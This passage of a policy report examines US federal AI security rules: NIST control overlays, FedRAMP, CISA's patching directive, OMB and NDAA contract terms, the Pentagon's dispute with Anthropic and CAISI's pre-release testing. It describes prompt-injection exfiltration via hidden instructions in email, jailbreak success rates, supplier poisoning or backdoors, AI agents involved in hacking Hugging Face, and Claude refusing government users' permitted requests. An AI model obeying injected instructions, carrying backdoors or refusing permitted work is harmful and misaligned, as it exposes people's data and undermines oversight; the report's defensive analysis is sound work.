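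The agency could also require the vendor to analyze threats to its training data and tools, under SA-11(2). That enhancement is not in the moderate baseline. Because the vendor hosts the model, the agency would still depend heavily on the vendor's account of what it found.

**Vulnerability scanning (RA-5).** A scanner compares installed software with a database of known flaws. NIST recommends scanning when a system goes live, after significant changes to the model or its data pipeline, and at regular intervals based on risk. It also recommends that scans cover machine learning frameworks and specialized libraries, some of which change often.

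Such a scan can find an outdated library but not a phrase that makes the model ignore its instructions. Penetration testing (CA-8), in which people try to break into the system, is better suited to finding such phrases and is on NIST's longer list. Its value depends on whether the testers write new attacks for this assistant or only run old ones, and CAISI's AgentDojo tests suggest that the difference could be large.

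**Preventing exfiltration (SC-7(10)).** Exfiltration means getting data out of a system without permission, as the EchoLeak attack did. The agency could stop the assistant from opening outside links, loading images from unknown servers or sending email without a caseworker's approval. NIST would add tests of whether an attacker can plant data that makes the model reveal more of what it learned in training.

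Data can still leak through the drafted reply. The agency cannot block these replies because the assistant exists to write to people outside the agency, and a busy caseworker may approve one without noticing that it contains someone else's account number. This control is not in the moderate baseline either, although it probably offers the best protection against a repeat of EchoLeak.

Least privilege limits how much a hijacked assistant can reach, exfiltration controls limit where the data can go, and good logs help the agency find out whom to notify. None of the six controls makes the model better at telling a claimant's request from an attacker's instruction.

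### The Cyber AI Profile and the secure development profile

NIST is also working on broader advice for people who run an organization's security program. Its Cybersecurity Framework lists outcomes that any such program should achieve, under the headings govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (NIST IR 8596; Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), a preliminary draft, applies that framework to AI.

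The Profile covers protecting AI systems, using AI for defense, and withstanding attackers who use AI. At the benefits agency, the first would include protecting the assistant. The agency might also use AI to sort security alerts, and it would have to train caseworkers to deal with convincing AI-written emails that ask for their passwords. The Profile helps managers decide which outcomes matter most, while the overlays are meant to specify which controls engineers should apply.

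Like the overlays, the Profile is behind schedule or close to it. Comments on the preliminary draft closed on January 30, 2026, and NIST planned to publish a fuller draft for public comment that year. NIST held three online working sessions in April and May. In mid-November, its *Cyber AI Profile* page still listed the project's status as "Reviewing Comments."

*Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile"* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026) describes concerns raised in the consultation about how to keep the Profile stable over time. Participants also wanted consistent terms for AI and more specific guidance based on risk. Stability and specificity conflict to some extent, because more specific advice goes out of date sooner. NIST may be right to keep the Profile general and put the details in the overlays, but this only works once the overlays exist.

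The secure development profile, SP 800-218A, is further along. NIST published the final version in July 2024 as an addition to its general guide to secure software development. It is meant mainly for organizations that build generative AI and other powerful general-purpose models. Its recommendations include checking the integrity of training data and protecting model weights from theft and tampering. The benefits agency cannot take these steps itself, because the vendor controls the data and the weights.

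NIST wrote SP 800-218A under the Biden order that Trump rescinded, but it has not dropped the document. In October 2026 the overlay project still listed it among its foundations. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* proposes linking the recommendations in SP 800-218A, and those in the unfinished guide to misuse, AI 800-1, to specific controls in SP 800-53. This would let an agency ask a vendor about security in terms its own assessors already use. NIST said this work also depends on resources.

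### Cloud services and FedRAMP

Most agencies rent AI from a cloud provider rather than running it on their own machines. The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), part of the General Services Administration, reviews cloud services so that each agency does not have to repeat the whole assessment. In May 2026, FedRAMP began calling its approval a "certification" instead of an "authorization" and replaced its impact levels with Classes A to D. The new term is clearer because each agency still has to authorize its own use of the service.

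According to ExecutiveGov, Class C covers common services that an agency may use throughout its organization or in important government services. The benefits assistant would probably need a service in this class. Class B is for lighter use that is not essential to an agency's work.

FedRAMP has been moving to a new process, 20x, that relies more on measurable evidence of security and less on long written descriptions. FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026) set August 31 as the first day providers could apply for Classes B and C under 20x. The older process, Rev5, closes to new applications on June 11, 2027. FedRAMP granted its first full Class C certification under 20x in the fall of 2026 and announced it on November 2.

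AI services got a head start. In August 2025, FedRAMP (2025) began giving priority to conversational AI for routine use by federal workers. A provider had to meet five criteria:

- offer business features such as single sign-on and access based on a user's role;
- keep customers' data separate, and not let model information learned from that data leave without the customer's permission;
- show demand from at least five major agencies or win a recommendation from the federal Chief Information Officers Council;
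- be available through a government-wide purchasing schedule;
- be able to meet the 20x requirements within two months.

None of these criteria addresses prompt injection, jailbreaks or poisoned training data. FedRAMP used them only to decide which services to review first, so they don't cover everything it checks. Even so, an agency that buys a prioritized service should not treat that priority as evidence that the model resists attack.

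ChatGPT Enterprise was the first service on the list. OpenAI (2026) announced in April that the product and OpenAI's API platform, which lets customers build software on the company's models, had reached the moderate level under 20x. FedRAMP lists the approval as Class C under the 20x pilot program.

The benefits agency can learn a lot from a certification like this about the vendor's data centers, staff access and separation of customers, but much less about what happens when the agency connects the service to 2,000 inboxes and a database of case files. The agency chooses those connections and their permissions, and it can make an assistant unsafe by giving it too much access, even on a well-secured cloud service. FedRAMP's (2026) rules for agencies, which were still in draft in May, included duties to review a service's configuration and keep monitoring it.

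### CISA's directive under the June order

Executive Order 14409 required CISA to issue binding directives within 30 days, by July 2, 2026. CISA issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04, on how quickly agencies must fix software flaws, after eight days, on June 10.

FISMA requires agencies to comply with such directives. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) cites that requirement and the section that lets the Secretary of Homeland Security issue the directives. For the national security and military systems that the directives do not cover, the White House gave the same 30 days to the Defense Department and the Committee on National Security Systems, which sets policy for the most sensitive networks.

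The directive replaces a simpler approach to deadlines with four questions about each flaw:

1. Is the affected system exposed to the public?
2. Is the flaw on CISA's list of those that attackers are known to have exploited?
3. Can an attacker automate every step of the attack?
4. Would the attacker gain total control of the system, or only partial control?

If a flaw meets all four criteria, the agency has three days to fix it and must check whether an intruder has already used it, according to CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*. Flaws with lower scores can wait longer, some until the next regular upgrade. At one large agency that CISA examined, 1% of flaws fell into the three-day group and 60% could wait for an upgrade.

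CISA (2026) gave attackers' use of AI as one reason for the hurry. Organizations were already slow to install patches. CISA officials cited a Verizon report that found organizations had fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on the exploited list in 2025, down from 38% the year before, and that the median fix took 43 days.

It is doubtful that agencies can meet three-day deadlines. Tod Beardsley, who used to run CISA's list of exploited flaws, expected such deadlines to come up often and wrote on LinkedIn that he was "dubious" more than a hundred agencies could meet them. Agencies have until December 7, 2026 to start meeting the directive's deadlines, so there is no record yet of whether they can. In the meantime, CISA has set very short deadlines. *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws* (DiMolfetta, 2026), published on Tuesday, October 27, reports on an order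 concerning PHP, a programming language that runs many websites.

The directive also forced FedRAMP to enforce its new rules on vulnerabilities sooner. FedRAMP (2026) had planned to make them mandatory in June 2027, with a grace period until 2028. It then moved the date to December 7, 2026, and said it would revoke the certification of any service still not following the rules after March 7, 2027. Cloud providers must now assume that attackers can automate an exploit unless they have evidence to the contrary. They can sometimes block the route to a flaw instead of fixing it immediately. The directive does not bind other contractors directly, but CISA told agencies to review their contracts, according to the law firm Wiley's *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026).

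BOD 26-04 appears to be the only binding directive that CISA has issued in response to the June order, although the White House asked for "Directives" in the plural. Its deadline for patches speeds up the defense of federal systems but does not improve AI-enabled defensive tools or make them easier to get, which the White House also wanted.

It also does little about attacks on AI systems themselves. CISA publishes its answers to the last three questions for flaws listed in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. A flaw in the software library that runs the benefits assistant can be listed there, but a model's general tendency to follow hidden instructions usually isn't, and there may be no patch for it.

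The question about public exposure also fits the assistant badly. The agency might well classify the assistant as an internal system because only caseworkers can log in to it, but anyone can send it instructions by email. FedRAMP asks whether an attacker could likely reach a flaw over the internet, which fits the assistant better.

### Do controls for ordinary software fit AI?

NIST argues for adapting the existing controls because AI systems run on the same servers and networks as other software, and agencies already have people who know how to choose, apply and assess SP 800-53 controls. A separate set of rules for AI would require new training and audits, and probably years of argument about which set applied to a system that was partly AI. An attacker could also get into the benefits assistant through many ordinary weaknesses, such as a stolen password or an unpatched server, without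 fooling the model.

The main objection to these controls is that many of them assume predictable software. One enhancement on NIST's longer list, SI-10(3), requires an organization to verify that a system behaves in a predictable and documented way when it receives invalid input. An engineer can do this for a web form by listing the kinds of invalid input and testing each. There is no such list for a language model, since an email that contains a hidden instruction is still a valid email.

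NIST staff accept much of this. Megas and colleagues write that the behavior and vulnerabilities of AI tend to be "harder to predict" than those of other computer systems, and that some vulnerabilities are inherent in the model or its training data. NIST also warns in the overlay outline that minor configuration changes could significantly alter how a predictive model behaves. An agency authorizes a system based on tests of that system, so the results may no longer hold once the vendor replaces the model behind the assistant.

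The objection is strong against controls that try to establish how a model will behave, such as input checking, but much weaker against controls that limit what a model can reach. Least privilege works the same way whether the assistant makes an honest mistake, follows an attacker's instruction or has a backdoor, because the database rejects any request the assistant lacks permission to make. Adapting the catalogue therefore seems the right choice for permissions, network limits and logs, where agencies also have the most experience.

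The assessment process needs a larger change. Assessors generally record whether a system satisfies a requirement or falls short of it, but resistance to hijacking is a matter of degree. Suppose tests show that the best available attack succeeds 0.5% of the time. That sounds low, but an attacker who sends one email to each of the 2,000 caseworkers could expect about ten successes:

> 2,000 × 0.005 = 10

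Those ten successes would expose at most 800 cases if access were limited to each caseworker's own files, but with a shared account, a single success could expose all 160,000. An authorizing official who knows only that the agency has "satisfied" its input checks cannot tell these situations apart. The official would need the attack success rate, the number of attempts it was based on, and the most damage one success could do, with new figures each time the vendor changed the model.

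Under SP 800-53, an agency can already ask for these figures. It can add penetration testing with new attacks to its baseline, set its own limit on the success rate, and treat a new model as a major change. But NIST has not yet told agencies to do so for generative AI, and small agencies are unlikely to have the staff to design such tests. Adapting existing controls was supposed to save time, but more than a year after NIST began, agencies still have no draft overlay for the kind of assistant that many of their employees already use.

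## Security terms in federal and defense contracts

An agency usually cannot order a vendor to disclose how well its model resists hijacking, but it can refuse to buy the model until the vendor does. Contracts let the government set requirements for AI companies that no statute regulates, as long as those companies want its business.

### OMB's rules on using and buying AI

In April 2025 OMB issued two memoranda, M-25-21 on using AI and M-25-22 on buying it. They replaced Biden's versions but kept much of the content. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2026) traces both administrations' memoranda to a decade of advocacy that also led to Biden's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. This origin probably explains why the required practices deal mainly with unfair or mistaken decisions and include little about attackers.

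The strictest rules in M-25-21 apply to "high-impact" AI. Under the definition quoted in the National Law Review, AI is high-impact when its output is "a principal basis" for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. Medical examples in Mondaq's *White House Memorandum Elaborates on Prior Executive Order* include diagnosing patients and allocating care under public insurance. The hypothetical benefits assistant would qualify if caseworkers relied mainly on its summaries to decide claims, but it might not if they read the files themselves and used it only to draft letters.

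Mondaq's *Watch What the Federal Government Does, Not What It Says* describes seven practices that OMB requires for high-impact AI. An agency must:

- test the system before deployment;
- assess its likely impact before deployment;
- monitor it afterward;
- train the people who operate it;
- keep a person in a position to oversee it and step in;
- offer a remedy or appeal to people it harms;
- collect feedback from users and the public.

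Agencies had 365 days, until early April 2026, to document that they followed these practices. They can waive a practice, but according to JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*, they must report waivers to OMB and disclose them publicly.

The testing is supposed to simulate the results an agency expects in real use. If the vendor will not share the model or its code, the agency can send the system inputs and study the answers. But a test of expected use does not have to include an attacker. The benefits agency could try its assistant on a thousand honest emails, find the summaries accurate, and still not know how the assistant handles one with a hidden instruction.

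M-25-22 requires agencies to state in contracts for high-impact systems what the vendor must do to support the required practices. Vendors may not train publicly available models on an agency's nonpublic data without the agency's consent. OMB also wants vendors to notify agencies before adding new AI features to a product already in use. That may be the most useful term for security, because a new feature can give a model access to data or tools that nobody has assessed.

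OMB added a third memorandum, M-26-04, in December 2025 to carry out a Trump order against ideological bias in language models. Some of the disclosures it requires also help with security. Vendors have to supply an acceptable use policy, a way to report bad outputs, and documents such as a model card, which typically describes how a developer trained and tested a model. None of the three memoranda sets a maximum attack success rate, so an agency concerned about hijacking has to ask vendors for their rates and decide what is acceptable.

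The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs the government-wide purchasing schedules, proposed standard AI contract terms in March 2026. The terms would bar vendors from training models on government data and require them to use American AI systems and report security incidents. They would also let agencies use a product for any lawful government purpose, which could override the developer's usage policy. The Defense Department had broken with Anthropic over the same demand a week earlier.

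### The defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026

Congress has gone further for defense purchases. The National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026, which became law on December 18, 2025, has two sections on AI security.

U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) concerns the Defense Department's own conduct. It gives the Secretary 180 days, until June 16, 2026, to put a department-wide AI security policy into effect. The policy must address prompt injection, jailbreaks, model extraction, tampering, data leakage and supply chain attacks. It must also cover serialization attacks, in which someone hides malicious code in a model file so that the code runs when a user loads it. Unlike the examples in the White House's Action Plan, this list includes prompt injection.

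Congress also asked for a report by August 31, 2026, on how well the department's practices work. The report must cover software that staff use without permission and models from companies in foreign countries of concern.

U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) is aimed at contractors that develop, deploy, store or host AI for the department. It protects much more than the finished model: source code, weights, training data, the methods used in development and the software for testing are all included. The rules are to reach contractors in stages:

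1. The department writes a security framework. It must cover insider threats, poisoned data, counterfeit parts, tampering, theft, monitoring and incident reporting.
2. It amends the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement, the rulebook for defense contracts, or takes similar action.
3. Contracting officers put the resulting requirements into contracts.

The framework is supposed to build on NIST's publications and the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, the program the department uses to check how contractors protect its information. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) called the mandate "an important first."

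Congress wanted the strictest requirements to apply to the most capable systems, which skilled attackers are most likely to target. The top level of protection should be similar to that of national security systems, the government's most sensitive computers. A company that trains a frontier model on ordinary commercial infrastructure might have to rebuild much of its security to meet that level, so Congress also told the department to weigh the security benefits against the drawbacks of slowing AI development.

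The only deadline in Section 1513 was June 16, 2026, for a progress update to Congress. The framework and the contract rule have no deadline, and contractors have no new obligations under the section until the department changes its contracts.

The division between the two sections could also leave a gap. Congress named prompt injection and jailbreaks in the section on the department's policy, but its list for contractors emphasizes theft and tampering. If the department follows only that list, a vendor could protect its model weights well and still sell an agent that is vulnerable to prompt injection. The department can close the gap because the contractor framework must cover "all relevant aspects" of security.

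Congress was still working on the fiscal 2027 act in early December 2026. An early subcommittee draft from the House Armed Services Committee would create a program for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities within the department, and a framework for deploying new models rapidly. Faster deployment could leave less time for the tests that Congress called for a year earlier, depending on how the framework is written. Provisions at that stage often change or are dropped before a final vote.

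### The Pentagon's break with Anthropic

The dispute between the Defense Department and Anthropic began over a contract term. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest public account. Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the department gave Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. That fall, officials demanded that Anthropic allow Claude "for all lawful uses." Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

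Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that surveillance law had not caught up with AI. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to accept the department's terms. If it did not, he would designate it a supply chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act, which would treat Claude as essential and force Anthropic to provide it without the restrictions. Amodei refused in a public statement.

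On February 27, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the designation and forbade anyone who did business with the military from conducting "any commercial activity with Anthropic." The formal paperwork followed on March 3.

Hegseth relied on two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts:

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
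|---|---|---|
| Origin | A defense authorization act passed in 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Source of the risk | An adversary who may sabotage or subvert a national security system | Any person who may sabotage or manipulate a product |
| Court | Federal district court in Northern California | Federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling | Unlawful (August 27, 2026) | Lawful, by 2 to 1 (September 25, 2026) |

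### Each side's case

Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating with Anthropic, first set out the government's reasons in a four-page memorandum. He warned that the company could disable or alter Claude during a military operation, and that the department would be running a "black box controlled by a hostile party." He cited Anthropic's criticism in the press and an executive's question about the use of Claude in an operation. In court, the government later stopped relying on the argument about interference during operations and argued instead that Anthropic might poison a future version of the model.

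A supplier could poison a model, and the backdoors that Hu and colleagues planted suggest that the department's own checks could miss it. But this is true of every supplier, and the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other black-box model. Officials' distrust of Anthropic was therefore the only remaining reason to single it out.

Anthropic answered that it could not see, change or shut off a model once the department had installed it. The department and outside cloud companies tested each new version, and the department decided when to install it. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the two restrictions, which existed only in the contract. Amodei had offered to help the department move to another supplier.

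### What the courts decided

The California court ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. It found that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public statements, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. The court also held that the law's definition of a supply chain risk concerns covert sabotage and does not fit a company that openly insists on a contract term.

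The department had also failed to follow required procedures. Its rules called for a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it instead. The law required Hegseth to consider milder measures, but the record contained no discussion of them. On March 4, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a possible contract, writing, "I think we are very close here." The government also conceded that no statute authorized Hegseth's ban on contractors' other dealings with Anthropic. The court left the department free to stop buying Claude by ordinary means.

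The D.C. Circuit, which had refused in April to suspend the other designation while it heard the case, upheld the designation in September. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design to keep it from performing authorized tasks (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The majority noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). It also found that the department had acted over an essential contract term, not over Anthropic's support for AI regulation, and that the company had received prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the decision. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

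The 2018 law's broader definition probably helped the government because it does not require an adversary. The judges also viewed similar facts differently. The California court had examined Claude's refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and found that the agency was using the ordinary commercial version, not the one for national security customers. Anthropic had worked with the government to fix the problem. The refusals are stronger evidence that a buyer should test a product before relying on it than that its maker might sabotage it.

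The September ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude and bar its use in defense work. It does not revive the government-wide ban or the wider boycott that the California court found unlawful.

On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (petition quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

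### Using a security power in a contract dispute

The Pentagon had a legitimate interest in the contract term. A military that builds a model into its operations needs to know the model will work when needed, and there is a good argument that elected officials, not a supplier, should decide which lawful operations to carry out.

An agency that finds a vendor's terms unacceptable usually buys from someone else. The department argued that this would not be enough, because Claude could still reach its systems through a subcontractor. This is a fair supply-chain concern, but Michael did not mention it in his memorandum, and the California court pointed to existing procurement rules that appear to deal with risky subcontractors.

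The government's other actions also make the security explanation harder to accept. Shortly before calling Anthropic's model a danger, Hegseth had threatened to compel the company to supply it. In April, while the designation was still in dispute, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, and news reports said the NSA had begun using it. The six-month phase-out is weaker evidence, since a department may need time to replace even a supplier it distrusts.

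CCIA, a technology trade group that had backed Anthropic in court, warned in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that other companies now have to guess when bargaining will be treated as a security risk. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026), the legal scholar Kevin Frazier argued that the judges had relied on a dictionary for key parts of the ruling, while Congress's own words pointed to different threats. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* suggests that OpenAI had Anthropic's treatment in mind when it signed its own Pentagon contract a day later. The timing is consistent with that explanation but doesn't prove OpenAI's reasons.

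The effect on what vendors disclose could matter more for security. Agencies depend on vendors to tell them where a model is unreliable, and Amodei's warning about autonomous weapons was partly such a disclosure. If a warning like that can help get a company blacklisted, other vendors have a reason to withhold theirs and sign the contract. Built-in refusals pose a similar problem. The government wants developers to block help with weapons and hacking, but the D.C. Circuit counted Claude's refusals in favor of the designation. Congress could reduce both problems by requiring specific evidence of tampering or hidden access before an agency designates a domestic supplier, and by leaving disagreements about permitted uses to ordinary procurement.

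## Government testing before a model is released

Contracts give an agency some control over the models it buys, but criminals can misuse a model that no agency has bought. To learn what a new model can do before its public release, the government depends on the developer to give federal testers access. CAISI does this testing under voluntary agreements dating back to 2024. In June 2026 the White House ordered a second review, centered on the NSA, for the models best at hacking.

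### CAISI's agreements with developers

CAISI announced its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. It has since renegotiated them to match the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. On May 5, 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

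The agreements let CAISI test a model before and after its release. By May it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased leading models. Developers often give CAISI versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. If an ordinary version refuses to write an exploit, testers can't tell whether it could have written one. A version without safeguards shows what a user could get after a successful jailbreak, or what a thief could do with stolen weights.

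Specialists from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings, which matters most for nuclear risks.

CAISI has no power to delay a release or order a fix. It can report what it finds to the developer, and NIST describes the aim as "voluntary product improvements."

CAISI's position within the government weakened during 2026. According to a person familiar with the matter cited in Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026), CAISI had to take down its May announcement soon after posting it, while the White House was working on the June order. The order never mentions CAISI, although it directs officials to consult the director of NIST, CAISI's parent agency.

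By November CAISI had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (Associated Press, via ABC News, 2026). Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Two former officials said that the White House had recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics worry that this could lead officials to soften findings that the industry dislikes, while others think it could bring the center more influence and money. Both could happen, and without published reports, outsiders would find it hard to tell whether findings had been softened.

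Some of the technical work has continued through partners. In October the company Scale AI released DualChem, a set of tests meant to help agencies judge the risks of AI models in chemistry, as FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reported. (CAISSI is CAISI's new abbreviation since the administration renamed it.)

### The evaluations of DeepSeek and GLM-5.2

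CAISI's published evaluations of Chinese models show most clearly how it works. The Chinese companies DeepSeek and Z.ai release their models' weights, so CAISI could test the models without an agreement, but only after anyone could download them.

CAISI published its DeepSeek evaluation on September 30, 2025. It compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks, according to CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models*. The American models did better in nearly every category and solved over 20% more of the software engineering and cybersecurity tasks.

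The gap between the DeepSeek and American models was wider on security. CAISI combined overtly malicious requests with a common jailbreaking technique. NIST reported that R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, responded to 94% of these requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. In simulated hijackings, R1-0528 was 12 times more likely than the American frontier models to follow malicious instructions, such as those to send phishing emails or leak login details.

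The 12-to-1 ratio leaves out the underlying success rates, which a company needs to know when deciding whether to let an agent read its email. If attacks on the American models succeeded 1% of the time, the rate for DeepSeek would be 12%, but if they succeeded 5% of the time, it would be 60%.

The 8% also applies only to one well-known technique, which American developers may already have trained their models to resist. The AgentDojo tests that NIST described had already shown that attacks written for a particular model can work much better than generic ones. The DeepSeek evaluation is therefore strong evidence that DeepSeek had done little to block familiar jailbreaks, but weaker evidence of how well the American models would resist new ones.

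CAISI also belongs to a department that promotes American technology, which is a reason to want outside confirmation of its results. Because DeepSeek's weights are public, other researchers can repeat the DeepSeek half of the comparison. CAISI also tested political content and found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American ones. That finding may matter to the government, but it has little to do with whether an attacker can take over a system.

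A later evaluation of a Chinese model was more favorable. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released on June 16, 2026, was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. Its overall abilities were similar to those of GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and its cyber abilities were similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. By these measures, GLM-5.2 was about six months behind the American companies' models overall and four months behind in cyber abilities.

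GLM-5.2's safeguards did not stop it from helping to develop exploits as an agent, and they blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of the American reference models. But the model seemed potentially harder to hijack or jailbreak than the other Chinese open-weight models CAISI had evaluated. The gap in hacking ability is probably the most important finding for policy, because it suggests that the head start defenders get when a company holds back a closed model may last only a few months.

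### The review in Executive Order 14409

Section 3 of the June order gave officials 60 days, until August 1, to set up the new review. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA had to design it, in consultation with the White House and the Commerce Department. The White House described a process with four main steps:

1. **Benchmark.** The agencies develop a classified way to measure a model's "advanced cyber capabilities" and set a threshold for coverage.
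2. **Designation.** The NSA's director decides what counts as a covered frontier model, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the President's science adviser, CISA's director and others. Developers can ask about a model while they are still building it.
3. **Government access.** The developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners." The terms have to protect the developer's secrets and guard against leaks by insiders.
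4. **Trusted partners.** The developer and the government together choose who else gets early access. The purpose is to promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

The White House then said that section 3 should not be read to authorize "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement." The disclaimer covers the development, publication, release, and distribution of new models, and it explicitly mentions frontier models.

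The order counts the 30 days back from a model's release to the trusted partners, though news reports often describe them as a review before public release. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out that the order does not define those partners or limit how long they can have the model to themselves. If a developer gives a model to the government on September 1 and to the partners on October 1, the order sets no date for releasing it to everyone else. The developer and the government could agree to keep the model within that group indefinitely.

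The order also does not define a failing test result, specify what happens after one, or require the developer to fix anything. Because the threshold for review depends only on cyber capabilities, a model that could help make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would not be reviewed. CAISI's agreements, by contrast, cover national security risks in general.

The disclaimer limits how officials can interpret section 3, but it does not stop them from using other laws against a model. Section 5 preserves agencies' existing statutory powers, including the Commerce Department's export controls. Under the same section, the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court. A developer that thought officials had turned the review into a license therefore could not sue based on the disclaimer alone, although it could challenge whatever other power they had used.

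### What has emerged about the August framework

On August 3, a White House official told reporters that the voluntary framework was complete by the deadline. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported that the official gave no details of its contents. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day, the White House went through the framework with a larger group of companies, including Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia.

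The order classified the benchmark but not the framework. The official told Axios that this did not mean the White House would "broadcast" the framework to everyone. It was still unpublished on October 13, when *The Many Open Questions*, by the technology policy specialist Conner (2026), listed among the unanswered questions which models the framework covers and who may see it. Most of what the public knows about the framework comes from unnamed people who attended the August meeting or heard about it, chiefly through Axios' *Scoop* (2026) and Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026).

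| Question | Answer | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Is the framework finished? | Yes, by the August 1 deadline | White House official |
| Do companies have to take part? | No | Text of the June order |
| How long can the government have a model first? | Up to 30 days | Text of the June order |
| Which models does it cover? | Closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose national security risks | Reported only |
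| Does it cover models with published weights? | No, and it does not restrict them after release | Reported only |
| When should a company submit a model? | As close to launch as possible | Reported only |
| Who reviews the model? | Officials from various parts of the administration | Reported only |
| How does the government protect the model? | High-security storage, detailed access logs and limits on employees' access | Reported only |
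| Who are the trusted partners? | Unknown | None |

The White House did not let participants scan or photograph the document, so they left the meeting without copies. In September, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quoted a source who said the definition of a covered model amounted to the government telling companies "you know what I mean." That definition may be enough for OpenAI or Anthropic, which talk to officials regularly, but a smaller developer has no good way to find out whether its next model will be covered.

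Leaving out models with published weights makes little sense for testing. Nobody can recall published weights, so testing before release matters more for those models than for closed ones. The reported reason is partly practical. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), said the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for Chinese models such as Kimi K3 or Qwen. He is right, since the White House cannot expect Chinese companies to volunteer, but that does not explain leaving out American developers that publish their weights.

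Some of those developers are unhappy about the exclusion too. According to Nolan, they fear customers will prefer closed models that seem to have the government's approval. Others see an advantage in avoiding the review, especially for companies trying to catch up with the leaders.

Testers who receive a model close to launch examine nearly the same product that users will get, which makes their results more relevant. But if they find a serious flaw, the developer has at most a few weeks to address it before the planned release, and retraining a frontier model can take longer. NIST's draft guide on misuse recommends testing during training, when a developer can still change course more cheaply.

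The reported limits on employees' access are ambiguous. Nolan took them to mean that a company's own staff might have restricted use of the model during the review, but they might apply only to the copy that the government holds. If Nolan's reading is right, the framework would address a risk that testing before public release usually misses, because a company can use a powerful model internally for months before releasing it. In July, agents running on an unreleased OpenAI model were involved in the hacking of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

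It is also unclear how selective the review will be. In August the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models, but did not name the companies taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). That would go far beyond reviewing a few models that are exceptionally good at hacking.

### How OpenAI released GPT-5.6

The government began influencing releases before it finished the framework. On June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models off the market. Two weeks later, OpenAI was ready to launch GPT-5.6.

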